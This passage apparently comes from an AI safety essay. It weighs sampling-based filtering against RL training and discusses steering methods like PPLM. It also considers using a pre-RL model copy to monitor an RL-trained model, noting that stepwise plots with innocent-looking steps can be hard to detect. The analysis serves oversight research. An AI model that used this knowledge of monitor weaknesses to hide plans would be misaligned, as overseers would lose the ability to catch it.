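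Another compromise is to rely on sampling only where a sound verifier exists, as with formal proofs, and to use RL elsewhere. This has no obvious advocates as a safety policy. RL also works best on tasks with sound verifiers, so developers would give up the most by avoiding it there. The case for relying on sampling is stronger for sensitive, low-volume work, such as checking the code that monitors other models, because drawing a hundred samples per answer is practical when there are only a few thousand answers.

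In the forum exchange, Dalrymple mentioned alternatives to RLHF that work more like accelerated filtering. One of them, PPLM, uses a separate, smaller model's evaluations to steer the main model as it writes, without changing the main model's weights. Stepwise search is similar and needs an evaluator that can identify promising beginnings.

A developer could also keep the RL-trained model and use a copy from before RL to monitor it. If RL has only made existing abilities more reliable, the copy should understand whatever the trained model does, and it would not share any motives that RL had added. However, spotting a plot can be harder than carrying one out, especially when each step looks innocent. Monitoring also works less well the more new abilities RL has taught the model.
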